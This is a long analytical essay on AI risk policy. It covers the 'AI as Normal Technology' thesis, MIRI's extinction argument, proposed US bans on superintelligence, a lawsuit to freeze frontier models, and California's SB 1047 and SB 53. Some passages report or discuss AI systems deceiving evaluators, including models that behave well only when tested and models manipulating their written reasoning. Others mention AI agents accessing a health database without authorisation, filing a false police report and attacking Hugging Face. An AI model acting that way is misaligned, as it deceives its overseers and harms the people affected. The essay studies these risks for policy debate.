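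Kapoor and his colleagues want more people to take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the bottlenecks that delay its effects. They use these two attitudes as the axes of a two-by-two chart. Many AI chief executives, they say, believe in the potential but neglect the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. The opposite group understands the bottlenecks but wants to keep existing professions and rules as they are. For Kapoor and his colleagues, taking both seriously in medicine would mean accepting that clinical trials delay new drugs and then asking how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

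The chart is unfair to some people who want to slow AI down. They may favour a slowdown because institutions adapt slowly and need the time. Kapoor and his colleagues acknowledge that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, so their disagreement with these people is about whether restricting developers is a good way to get it.

Their expectation that capabilities will "continue improving quickly" concedes little, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. The 2025 guide described researchers as nowhere close to it and argued that it would not produce superintelligence, because the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the technology. They acknowledged in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened.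 By July 2026 that condition was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the continuity with the past. He added that he was not very worried about the prospect. In November, STABL listed measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on its research agenda.

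STABL's founders doubt that self-improvement is close, because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This result is useful evidence about full automation, but AI can speed up AI research without writing an acceptable paper alone, for instance by running experiments that people design. OpenAI and Anthropic both report using it heavily in this way.

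### When society cannot recover

Resilience is an obvious remedy for harms that a society can survive and learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor use the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens's definition of a resilient system as one that keeps its essential functions through a shock. A system destroyed by the shock cannot recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy also includes barriers such as DNA screening, so it does not depend wholly on recovery. For unrecoverable harms, it depends on whether barriers outside the AI model would be reliable enough.

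In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument, but thought that AI's unexpected and dangerous abilities could justify extraordinary government action, including bans on releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, that such action has serious drawbacks. It restricts people before anyone has shown harm, puts the burden on companies instead of attackers, and often bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, it would also gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones.

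The reply concedes that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection against misuse, and that part of the case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. The reply cites automated tools for finding software flaws as a hopeful precedent. These tools have long worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better.

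But defenders do have to go through the slow process, so delaying attackers by a few months can matter a great deal. Suppose a company restricts a model that can break into a common type of hospital software, freely available models match it after six months, and hospitals need 18 months to replace the software. Attackers would then have a year to break in, and delaying them by another six months would halve that time. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restricting access might help in the short run, and they worry about poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. They also admit that American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

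In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic. They argue that people find destructive uses of a new technology before constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building, and that society can no longer consistently absorb the resulting shocks. The history of software flaws shows that this is not inevitable, but developers could release a new version of their software within days, and there is no such quick repair for a pathogen.

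Open models raise a further problem because a government that encourages their release can later change its policy, for example by ending a subsidy, but cannot recall models that are already public.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect misaligned systems to be filtered out, because an AI system has to prove itself on lesser decisions before anyone gives it power over important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down long before it controlled a factory. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems but not for one that behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. Pachocki's report that models are getting better at manipulating their own written reasoning suggests that the problem is getting harder. For harms of this kind, Narayanan and Kapoor's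 preference for resilience depends on a separate premise, that people can keep AI from gaining too much power even if they can't verify its goals.

### Has AI spread slowly?

The economic evidence from the first half of 2026 fits Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast. In their summary of Thompson's observations, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the adoption of generative AI normal to the point of boring. That is a scholar's opinion, not a survey finding. National statistics can also miss a change that is large but recent or confined to a few industries.

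Much of the argument is about how to measure diffusion. The guide argues that it depends on how long people use a tool and for what, not just on whether they have access to it. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but in 2024 only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These figures were good evidence in 2025 against claims of instant transformation, but they are too old to show how people used AI in late 2026.

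OpenAI's count of agent-workdays suggests that AI has spread quickly inside AI companies. Narayanan told his audience in July that the pressure to adapt had reached software engineers and AI researchers first. The theory can explain this, since errors in code are often easy to find and AI companies can change their own workflows at will. But the exception is awkward for the theory because recursive self-improvement requires AI to spread only within a few companies, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay it.

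*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes the claim of slow diffusion and five others, including one about the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides mostly talk past each other. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two sides wrote together for Asterisk, explains that the AI 2027 side expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, while the other side expects gradual, year-on-year change. Kapoor and Narayanan say that both sides still support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

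### The quarrel over the word

Some critics object that nothing about AI is normal. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts the points about benchmarks and slow diffusion but predicts that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the future Narayanan expects, in which machines do much of today's work, would be highly abnormal. Narayanan replies that "normal" does not mean mundane, like a hammer or a toothbrush, and that he expects change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The guide concedes that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world.

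In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) objects to more than the name "normal technology". theahura thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better, and argues that if it will, no jobs will remain. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and unaided people because people use AI too. They expect much future work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. That answer holds only as long as a person adds something that another AI system could not.

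The guide also calls the thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim, because most people already accept that a technology's effects depend on how society uses it. A claim that weak cannot support rejecting nonproliferation, so Narayanan and Kapoor need their stronger and more disputed claims that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible and that people can control AI without solving alignment.

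Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, objects from the other direction in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She notes that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had recently called much of AI "snake oil", and asks whether the products improved or people just got used to the deception. She argues that "normal" implies a story in which technology always advances towards progress and people can only adapt. Drawing on the historian David Noble, she says such stories hide the corporate and military interests that determine what engineers build. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), are equally scornful of the rival story of superintelligence, which they trace to 1990s science fiction.

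Watters admits her reading may be ungenerous, and it is partly unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism in the essay's opening pages and propose many ways for people to shape AI's use. But they also say AI "is not going away" and treat its spread mainly as something to manage and often to encourage, so a school that wants to refuse AI altogether will find little support in their work.

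### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive new one should move anyone much, because their argument does not depend on capabilities. They have named other observations that would count against them:

- AI clearly outperforms trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
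- Organisations adopt AI for high-stakes tasks so quickly that regulators cannot intervene in time.
- AI begins to help attackers more than defenders, which would undermine their case against restricting dangerous capabilities.
- Developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

The forecasting prediction is the easiest to test, since AI and human forecasters can compete on the same questions. A tie between AI and a professional team would be consistent with the prediction, and a large, lasting lead for AI would refute it. But "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that it has not settled how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. It calls the adoption rate "a key metric" but doesn't say what rate would count as fast. Self-improvement is a matter of degree, so people can disagree about whether it has begun, as OpenAI's two definitions show.

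The last observation is the most troublesome because of its timing. If self-improvement is as abrupt as its believers expect, governments would have little time to adopt another policy once they had evidence that the framework had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor hope to learn earlier. They plan to turn their tests of AI agents into a warning system that shows when agents pass the thresholds needed for large effects in each field, and STABL will repeat its research trials as models improve. It is reassuring that a paper is rejected today, but a government that relies on this should decide in advance what it will do when reviewers start accepting such papers.

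## Campaigns to pause or ban superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor would rethink their policy if AI began to automate its own development. Campaigners for a halt think that would be too late, and they want governments to stop work on superintelligence before anyone builds it. They disagree about how much of the danger people can foresee. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two employees of AI companies who supported the bill for different reasons. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wants a ban because he thinks the outcome is uncertain, and said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, wants one because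 he expects an existential catastrophe, which he called the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

### A predictable end by an unknown route

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the most confident forecast. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The argument has four steps:

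- AI will not stop at human level. In Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AI can also help to improve itself, which people can do only slowly.
- A superintelligence will pursue goals, because finishing long and difficult tasks means steering towards a result when obstacles appear.
- The goals will be the wrong ones. Developers reward behaviour they can see, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour.
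- Wrong goals will be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares make the same case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They illustrate the third step with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Humans later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste without the calories that made it useful.

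These arguments don't predict when superintelligence will arrive. MIRI's researchers were uncomfortable ruling out that AI more capable than any person would arrive within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim to know how a superintelligence would kill people. They compare this to playing Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. An amateur can predict that she will lose but not which moves Stockfish will make, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish does.

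The reasoning is sound in principle. Write D for the disaster. Its probability is an average over the possible routes:

P(D) = Σ P(route) × P(D | route)

If the disaster is at least 95% likely on every route, it is at least 95% likely overall, even if nobody knows which route events will take. Similarly, Sornette's ruler falls whichever way it tips.

The analogy cannot justify the 95% figure. The amateur is confident that she will lose because she knows that Stockfish is trying to beat her, that it has beaten better players many times, and that both sides start with equal pieces. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and MIRI infers its hostility to human interests in the second and third steps of its argument. People would also start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, and a weak player with a large enough material advantage can beat a strong one. Yudkowsky and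 Soares answer that nobody knows all the rules of the real world, so a superintelligence would have moves that people had never thought to guard against. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how much power intelligence gives, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

The conclusion also depends on all four steps being right. As with the four-step emergency response, 90% confidence in each step gives only about 66% confidence in the conclusion, and 95% confidence in the conclusion would require almost 99% in each step. The case for restriction requires much less confidence. In the earlier model, with an even chance of warning, raising p from 2% to 66% raises the expected loss from waiting from 10.2 to about 337. A reader can therefore think the book's title is badly overconfident and still find the risk too high to accept.

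### Reassurance from a good record

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* that people should not be reassured because AI models have wiped no one out so far and most are pleasant to use. In his parable, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, points out that everyone who withdrew after two years received 144% of their stake. He calls this pure observation and dismisses doubts about the manager's honesty as theory. A critic replies that any prediction from past data requires a theory, and that believing the manager is honest is as much a theory as believing he is scheming.

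Bayes' rule makes the point exactly:

odds of fraud after the record = odds before × P(record | fraud) / P(record | honesty)

Yudkowsky thinks an AI model's record of good behavior doesn't change the odds that it is safe. In his view, models too weak to plan a takeover will not attempt one, whatever their goals, and models capable enough to recognize what developers want to see will behave that way. Similarly, a fraudster who wants larger deposits pays his first investors as reliably as an honest manager would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the payments don't change the odds that he is honest.

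In practice the ratio is seldom exactly 1. If weaker models tend to reveal bad goals before they learn to hide them, years of good behaviour are some evidence of safety. It is also unclear how many people Yudkowsky was answering. One reviewer on LessWrong, the forum that carries the essay, could find nobody who made the spokesman's argument in 2024. The nearest example was the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark in 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another reviewer thought the argument had been common and had faded since the essay appeared. In addition to citing the record, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons why institutions would filter out misaligned systems.

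Critics of MIRI often call its view unfalsifiable because the decisive test would kill everyone who could record the result. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the spokesman also complains of unfalsifiability when the scheme's critic will not say that it must collapse within two years. The critic replies that it is easier to refute the claim that a coin always lands heads than the claim that it is fair, but this is no reason to believe that it always lands heads. He adds that we may not know whether someone running blindly towards a cliff will have fallen after five seconds, but this uncertainty does not make it more likely that the runner can fly.

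These replies deal with the demand for a date. They do not deal with a broader worry, that MIRI's supporters could read good behaviour as concealment and bad behaviour as confirmation. The rules of probability forbid this, as Yudkowsky himself explained in a 2007 essay, "Conservation of Expected Evidence". For any observation E,

P(D) = P(D | E)P(E) + P(D | not E)P(not E)

so if E would raise the probability of disaster, its absence has to lower it. Anyone who became more worried when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face should become slightly less worried with each month that passes without such an attack. MIRI's individual steps are also open to test. If researchers learned to read a model's goals directly and repeatedly found the ones they had intended, that would count heavily against the third step.

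### Dates that can be wrong

The AI Futures Project bases a similar policy on measurements. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, extended trends in computing power and in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, then added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. *AI 2027* presented this as one plausible course of events. By the end of 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his median estimate for the automation of coding to late 2029, and in spring 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028.

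Moving a forecast by more than a year within a few months shows that the trends leave the date very uncertain. It also shows forecasters responding to evidence, which MIRI seldom has to do because its claim has no date. The revisions matter less to the group's policy than one might expect, because the policy depends on the gap between when superintelligence arrives and when the safety work that Lifland wants finished first is done. If that work needs ten years and superintelligence is three years away, pushing the forecast back two years still leaves too little time.

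The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. MIRI argues that the outcome is the same whoever wins, which would leave no reason to resume.

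### Control and consent

Two public appeals rely less on forecasts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories complained that even the developers could not understand, predict or reliably control what they were building. Sanders later drew on the letter for another bill, a moratorium on new AI data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the letter's central question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The signatories held that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

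The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

An argument from consent can succeed even if the risk is small. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 1% can still object that a few companies are imposing that chance on everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs about risk. The signatories in effect apply the same reasoning to companies, asking why a company should be free to expose the public to a danger because of its own controversial belief that the danger is manageable.

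The campaigns' argument is stronger where the harm would fall on people who had no say. But cars and power stations also impose risks on bystanders, and nobody asks each bystander for permission. Consent matters more as the possible harm grows, so the argument still requires at least a rough judgment of how severe the harm could be. The statement also leaves open who would declare a consensus, and whether a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress would count as buy-in. The prohibition would never end if researchers kept disagreeing as they do now.

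### Warning signs in a statute

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a level that GPT-4 had probably already passed (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter. Sanders said that "when you are racing towards a cliff," you "hit the brakes".

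The sponsors had trouble defining what they wanted to ban. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say existing models already meet that definition. The version they introduced three weeks later covers systems that outperform people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

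If the feedback framing is right, a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, so the sponsors extended the bill to cover earlier signs. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

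Reason correctly objects that the sponsors say today's models can already do both of these things. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Supporters of MIRI could reply that the law is meant to stop current development. But the sponsors describe the pause on advanced AI as temporary, and the list of precursors would turn much of it into a lasting ban.

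The list has a deeper weakness as a set of warning signs. A precursor helps people foresee an event if it appears beforehand and is rare at other times. Once every leading model has a trait, it no longer distinguishes a safe year from a dangerous one. Research automation is also a matter of degree. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei notes that companies have for years used AI to filter data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. A statute could set a threshold for something measurable, such as how much AI speeds up research, but developers would then have to let outsiders measure it. A fixed list can also omit the sign that turns out to matter. The phrase "could lead to" guards against that, but it is vague, and people who could go to prison for breaking the law need to know what it forbids.

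Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. The new bill would need to define the term, which the first bill uses once without explanation.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege five unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

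The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants' own statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in its November share filing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing that "unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong".

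The plaintiffs use these statements to show that the companies know their products are dangerous, which is close to arguing that the harm is foreseeable. Under American negligence law, a defendant can be liable for a general kind of harm that a reasonable person would have expected, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. MIRI reasons about extinction in much the same way. The suit is not a negligence claim, but the same idea explains how the plaintiffs can say both that the companies do not understand their own models and that they know what those models may do. A company can expect a kind of harm without understanding its models well enough to predict how that harm would happen.

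The quotations vary in value as evidence. Altman's remark is more than a decade old, and "really, really badly" can describe many outcomes short of extinction. The share filing is more formal, though companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. The statements show what executives believed or chose to disclose, not how large the risk is. Still, a company that has told Congress its technology could be catastrophic will struggle to convince a judge that the danger is imaginary.

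The plaintiffs also describe harm that has already happened, including one AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another's false report to the Philadelphia police. A court can deal with such incidents more easily than with extinction. But the incidents support an order against careless deployment better than a freeze on all development, because using them to predict a global disaster assumes that small and large failures come from the same process.

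If the suit succeeds, it could also make future dangers harder to spot in time, because executives would have a reason to stop giving warnings that could be used as evidence against them. Compulsory incident reports and whistleblower protections would reduce this problem by making the public less dependent on what executives volunteer.

### The costs of a halt

A ban could also have effects that nobody foresees, so someone who argues for a ban because AI is unpredictable has to apply the same doubt to the ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in September (ITIF, 2026) that Sanders's ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices. Other harms are harder to estimate. Research might move to secret projects or to less careful countries. Chips might accumulate during a long pause, so that progress jumps when the pause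 ends.

Campaigners reply that a government can lift a ban, while nobody can reverse extinction. This is a good reason to accept large sacrifices, but it overstates how reversible a ban is, because a patient who dies waiting for a delayed treatment does not benefit when the law changes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause of several years may be necessary, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

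Whether a ban is unilateral matters more than how much it costs. Suppose a ban costs $1 trillion in lost benefits, and the catastrophe would be a thousand times worse and come without warning. If the ban halves the probability of catastrophe, it is worth the cost if that probability would otherwise be above 0.2%. Even many sceptics would put the risk higher than that. But if the ban hands the lead to less careful developers abroad, it increases the danger, and a higher estimate of the danger makes the ban look worse.

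MIRI accepts that American rules are not enough. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary on another bill, it says that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone and that domestic regulation is valuable partly as a foundation for international coordination. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to pursue international agreements and export controls. Their ban would apply whether or not other countries joined, while Lifland's pause would end if negotiations failed.

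## California's frontier AI bills and the federal moratorium

Two years before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, Californians were debating State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against disasters of a kind that had never happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. Between the veto and the signing, members of Congress tried to bar all states from regulating AI for ten years. In all three fights, people cited uncertainty both as a reason to act before the evidence arrived and as a reason to wait.

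### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by spending more than $10 million to further train a covered model.

The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included equally serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. A final clause added "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so the definition also covered dangers that legislators had not foreseen.

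Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

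The largest penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose computing power cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

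The two thresholds worked against each other as computing became cheaper. If c is the price of one operation in dollars, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than

max(10²⁶, 10⁸/c)

operations. At a price of 10⁻¹⁸ dollars the two tests coincide. If the price then halves, training with 10²⁶ operations costs only $50 million, and a model has to use twice as many operations before the bill applies. A state agency would have set the computing threshold from 2027, but it could not have lowered the $100 million test.

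### Before the harm or after it

Supporters of SB 1047 argued that it had to pass before the harm occurred because nobody could predict when that would be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn of dangers as serious as human extinction. Opponents replied that legislators should deal with harms they could observe. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained to State Senator Scott Wiener that his bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes.

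Taken literally, the opponents' argument would rule out most safety law, since governments regulate nuclear power stations without waiting for each design to have an accident. The argument is stronger as an objection to the remedy. SB 1047 required "reasonable care", and courts usually work out what that means from past accidents and established practice. Frontier AI had little of either, so a developer could not be sure what a court would accept. In terms of the earlier model, supporters claimed that the chance of timely warning (q) was low, opponents claimed that the share of the danger a rule would remove (e) was low, and both could be right.

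The two sides also disagreed about what to regulate. Supporters wanted to regulate the model, because its developer can test it before anyone else and one model can cause harm in many ways. Opponents preferred to regulate uses, so that a hospital's diagnostic tool would face stricter rules than a program that drafts emails. Rules for uses can address harms in a known setting, but they do little about a model that someone steals or that escapes its developer's control.

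AI companies were on both sides of the debate, a departure from the usual split between industry and its critics. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Anthropic, Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety among the bill's supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi among its opponents.

### Newsom's veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He also disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

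His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote. He gave no evidence for this forecast, but it was reasonable. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power.

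Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Wiener mocked the combination of objections, saying that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough. The objections are consistent, because a badly aimed rule can both burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. However, Newsom did not propose a broader bill, which could have addressed his concern about missing dangerous models.

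Near the end of his veto message, in the passage most important to the argument about predictability, Newsom refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that the same day he announced work with leading researchers on such an analysis. He was asking for a law based on how AI develops over time, which is close to the trend framing.

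It is sensible to want a curve of AI capabilities, which can help a government decide how soon to act. But the curve cannot do everything the veto message requires. It is little help in predicting what form a disaster will take, and a model's capabilities can depart abruptly from it, as Mythos Preview's did. Newsom also wrote of "demonstrable risks" and "actual threats", and praised bills about "specific, known risks". A government that insists on demonstrable risks may not act until a catastrophe has happened.

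In a reply published by the California State Senate, Wiener denied that the bill lacked empirical evidence. He said the companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were "real and rapidly increasing", and he added that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. The second point is stronger, because a developer that has promised to test its models has less reason to object to a law that makes the promise binding.

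### From uncertainty to gathering evidence

Newsom's experts published their findings on 17 June 2025. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the project's three leaders, had criticised SB 1047 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how dangerous AI is, both reviewed the draft.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) report in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that partial evidence supports all three views, whereas Newsom's phrase implies a single trajectory. They also found signs of growing danger. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

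They concluded from this uncertainty, as neither side had in 2024, that policymakers who lack evidence should make rules that produce it. They also argued that models, simulations and historical cases can count as evidence for a law, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause enormous damage without watching one explode. Nuclear damage is easier to predict, though, because physicists have a well-tested theory of explosions, and no such theory exists for the behaviour of advanced AI.

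The next step in the argument is that opportunities to act do not last. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security since the 1970s, but the internet's designers had built it for a small community that trusted one another, and the flaws were hard to remove once everyone depended on it. The case is an example of Collingridge's dilemma in which the outcome is known. It is weaker evidence about what officials should have done, since stricter security might also have slowed the internet's growth.

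People outside the tobacco and oil companies were uncertain about the harms of smoking and global warming partly because the companies hid what they knew. In 1954, tobacco companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking while their own research confirmed the harm. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

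Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same thing. The comparison is inexact because several AI executives, if anything, exaggerate their products' dangers. But a company can warn loudly about AI in general while withholding a bad test result for the model it is about to sell, so general warnings are no substitute for disclosing particular findings.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend publishing safety practices, having outsiders evaluate safety, protecting whistleblowers and creating a system for reporting harmful incidents. They endorse no particular bill. They say that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, "and we are uncertain if they will be", inaction would be extremely harmful. They also recommend that governments keep revising the thresholds in their rules, and replace computing power as the measure if it stops being a good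 one.

### What SB 53 changed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Anthropic had supported it as part of its case for transparency laws. The legislature followed the experts closely and cited them in its findings, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters if AI speeds up AI research before the public sees the results.

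| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required |
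| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% | $1 million |
| Who can change the computing threshold | A state agency | The legislature |

BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists the penalty for violating SB 53. The penalty is small for the large developers the law covers, so the law relies mostly on publicity and on developers' wish to avoid being caught breaking their own rules.

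SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised in 2024, although the legislature admitted in its findings that smaller companies' models might also come to pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Signing it was partly consistent with his veto of SB 1047, because requiring the wrong companies to publish information does less damage than requiring them to withhold a product. It is harder to reconcile with his demand for adaptability, because SB 1047 would have let an agency update the threshold every year, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

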